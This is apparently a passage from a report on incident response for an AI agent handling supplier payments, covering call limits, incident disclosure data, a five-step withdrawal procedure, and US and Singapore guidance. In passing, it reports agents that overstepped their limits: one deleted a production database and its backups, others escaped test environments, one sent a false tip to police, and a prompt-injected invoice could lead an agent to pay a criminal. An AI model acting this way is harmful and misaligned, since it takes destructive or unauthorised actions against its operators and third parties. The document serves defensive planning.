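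The limit on calls caps the bill for running the agent, which payment limits do not cover. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security company Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. That is roughly $3.30 a call, so a limit of 100 calls would have kept the charges to about $330.

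People are usually too slow to limit such damage. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, a security company. They estimated that it took about seven hours to detect an incident involving an insider and another eight to respond. Most of those incidents involved employees rather than AI, but the accounting agent ran up its bill in far less than 15 hours.

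An agent can do damage before even an automatic stop takes effect. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and erased a company's main database and every backup, causing a 30-hour outage. To guard against actions this fast, a firm has to withhold permission to take them and keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

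### Manifold's record of incidents

Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, keeps a public list of AI agent incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that by 30 October 2026 the list contained 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action in the incident to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Some companies may have known for weeks before they told anyone, so this figure doesn't measure how long they took to notice.

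The list covers publicly reported cases in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. It leaves out errors that firms kept private or never found, so it cannot show how often agents fail. Including only public cases probably also makes the median too short, because slower disclosures of recent incidents are still missing. An incident from September 2026 could be on the list by 30 October only if the company disclosed it within two months. The cases range from escapes from test environments to attacks through software suppliers, so few are likely to resemble a wrong payment date.

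Most disclosures would do little to help a firm avoid the same mistake. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

Delays in detecting and confirming incidents suggest how long to keep logs. TechRadar's contributor cites a false tip that went undetected for 72 days after one of Anthropic's models sent it to the Philadelphia police, and a breach that Google took about four months to confirm. A firm that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record of either incident by then. The distributor should keep its agent's logs for at least a year, and payment records for as long as it keeps its accounts.

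### The order of withdrawal

Suppose that at 2:10 p.m. the finance manager sees the agent paying the wrong accounts. The bank has already sent six payments, worth $12,000, and is holding four more, worth $8,000, for its 5 p.m. batch. The distributor should act in this order:

1. **Stop the runs.** Staff end the current run and switch off the agent's schedules and triggers, or it will start again tomorrow. Anyone who notices a fault should be able to do this without asking.
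2. **Revoke the credentials at the provider.** The administrator withdraws the agent's tokens in the mail system, the accounting system and the bank's own settings. This includes refresh tokens and any keys stored in a connector.
3. **Cancel what is waiting.** The finance manager cancels the four payments through her own login and asks the bank to recall the other six. The clerk deletes any messages that the sending program is holding.
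4. **Repair the records.** The administrator first saves the log and the agent's configuration, because repairs can overwrite evidence. Staff then correct bank details and payment statuses, and look for mail filters, forwarding rules and shared links that the agent created.
5. **Notify those affected.** The firm tells the suppliers who are still waiting for their money, and anyone whose information the agent disclosed. Data protection law may also require a report to a regulator within days.

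The third step is easy to forget. Once the bank has accepted a payment for its next batch, it no longer needs the agent's credential, so revoking that credential would not stop the $8,000 from being paid. If two people are available, one can cancel the payments while the other revokes access. Filters and shared links also keep working after the agent loses access.

Parkinson and colleagues note that revocation takes time to spread between systems, that services may keep copies of a token, and that requests already in progress can still finish. The administrator should write down the time of the revocation, try a harmless search through the old connection, and check the provider's log for later calls.

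Changing the approval setting does not replace these measures. If the finance manager switches the agent from "Never ask" to "Always ask", only that product will request confirmation more often, and the token will keep every scope it had. Another agent sharing the connection, or a thief with a copy of the token, would not trigger the prompt. In OpenAI's workspace agents, "Always ask" does not cover reading, so the agent could still search the mailbox. Anyone who can edit the agent may also be able to change the setting back.

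Deleting the agent may not be enough, because the mail service can still list the connection as approved. The administrator should remove it there and ask the agent's maker to delete any copies of the firm's data. Rehearsing the whole sequence once is worthwhile because it may show that only one person can revoke the bank credential, which would cause a delay if she were away.

### Guidance from public bodies

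On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Those on preparation include least privilege, strict lists of permitted network addresses, and a way to block or end an agent's activity quickly. They also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes.

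The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, although it may also apply to firms that use them. Its definition of a control incident requires the agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed, such as unauthorised messages and financial transactions. Prompt injection counts as an instruction, so if a planted line in an invoice led the distributor's agent to pay a criminal, the payment would fall outside the definition. The distributor should use a wider definition for its own records, because it would lose the same $2,000 whether or not the agent had been instructed to pay.

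TechRadar's contributor, whose company sells security services, also objects that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not accounts, permissions and tokens. This omission matters more to the distributor than to an AI laboratory, because a firm that rents an agent usually cannot inspect the model or the computer it runs on. It can, however, see which tokens exist and how they have been used in its own systems.

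Singapore's guidance appeared in July 2026 and has a broader scope. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote it after a scientific meeting that Singapore convened, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Several match the controls in this section, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent while it is working). Others concern testing before deployment, resistance to attack and the behaviour of several agents together.

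The US document is more useful once something has gone wrong, because it covers incidents through to recovery and reporting. Singapore's principles are a better checklist for a firm that has not yet connected its agent. Bengio and colleagues caution that the evidence for these measures varies, and that methods for managing several agents at once are still being researched. They describe their main report as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, and the US practices are voluntary, so the distributor has no legal duty under either.

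The distributor could also adopt the US agencies' idea of a near miss, an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Whenever the payment program rejects an altered account number or the sending program blocks an address, that program should add the case to a list for the finance manager. Three blocked payments to the same new account in one week would be a good reason to stop the agent and look for the email that prompted them.
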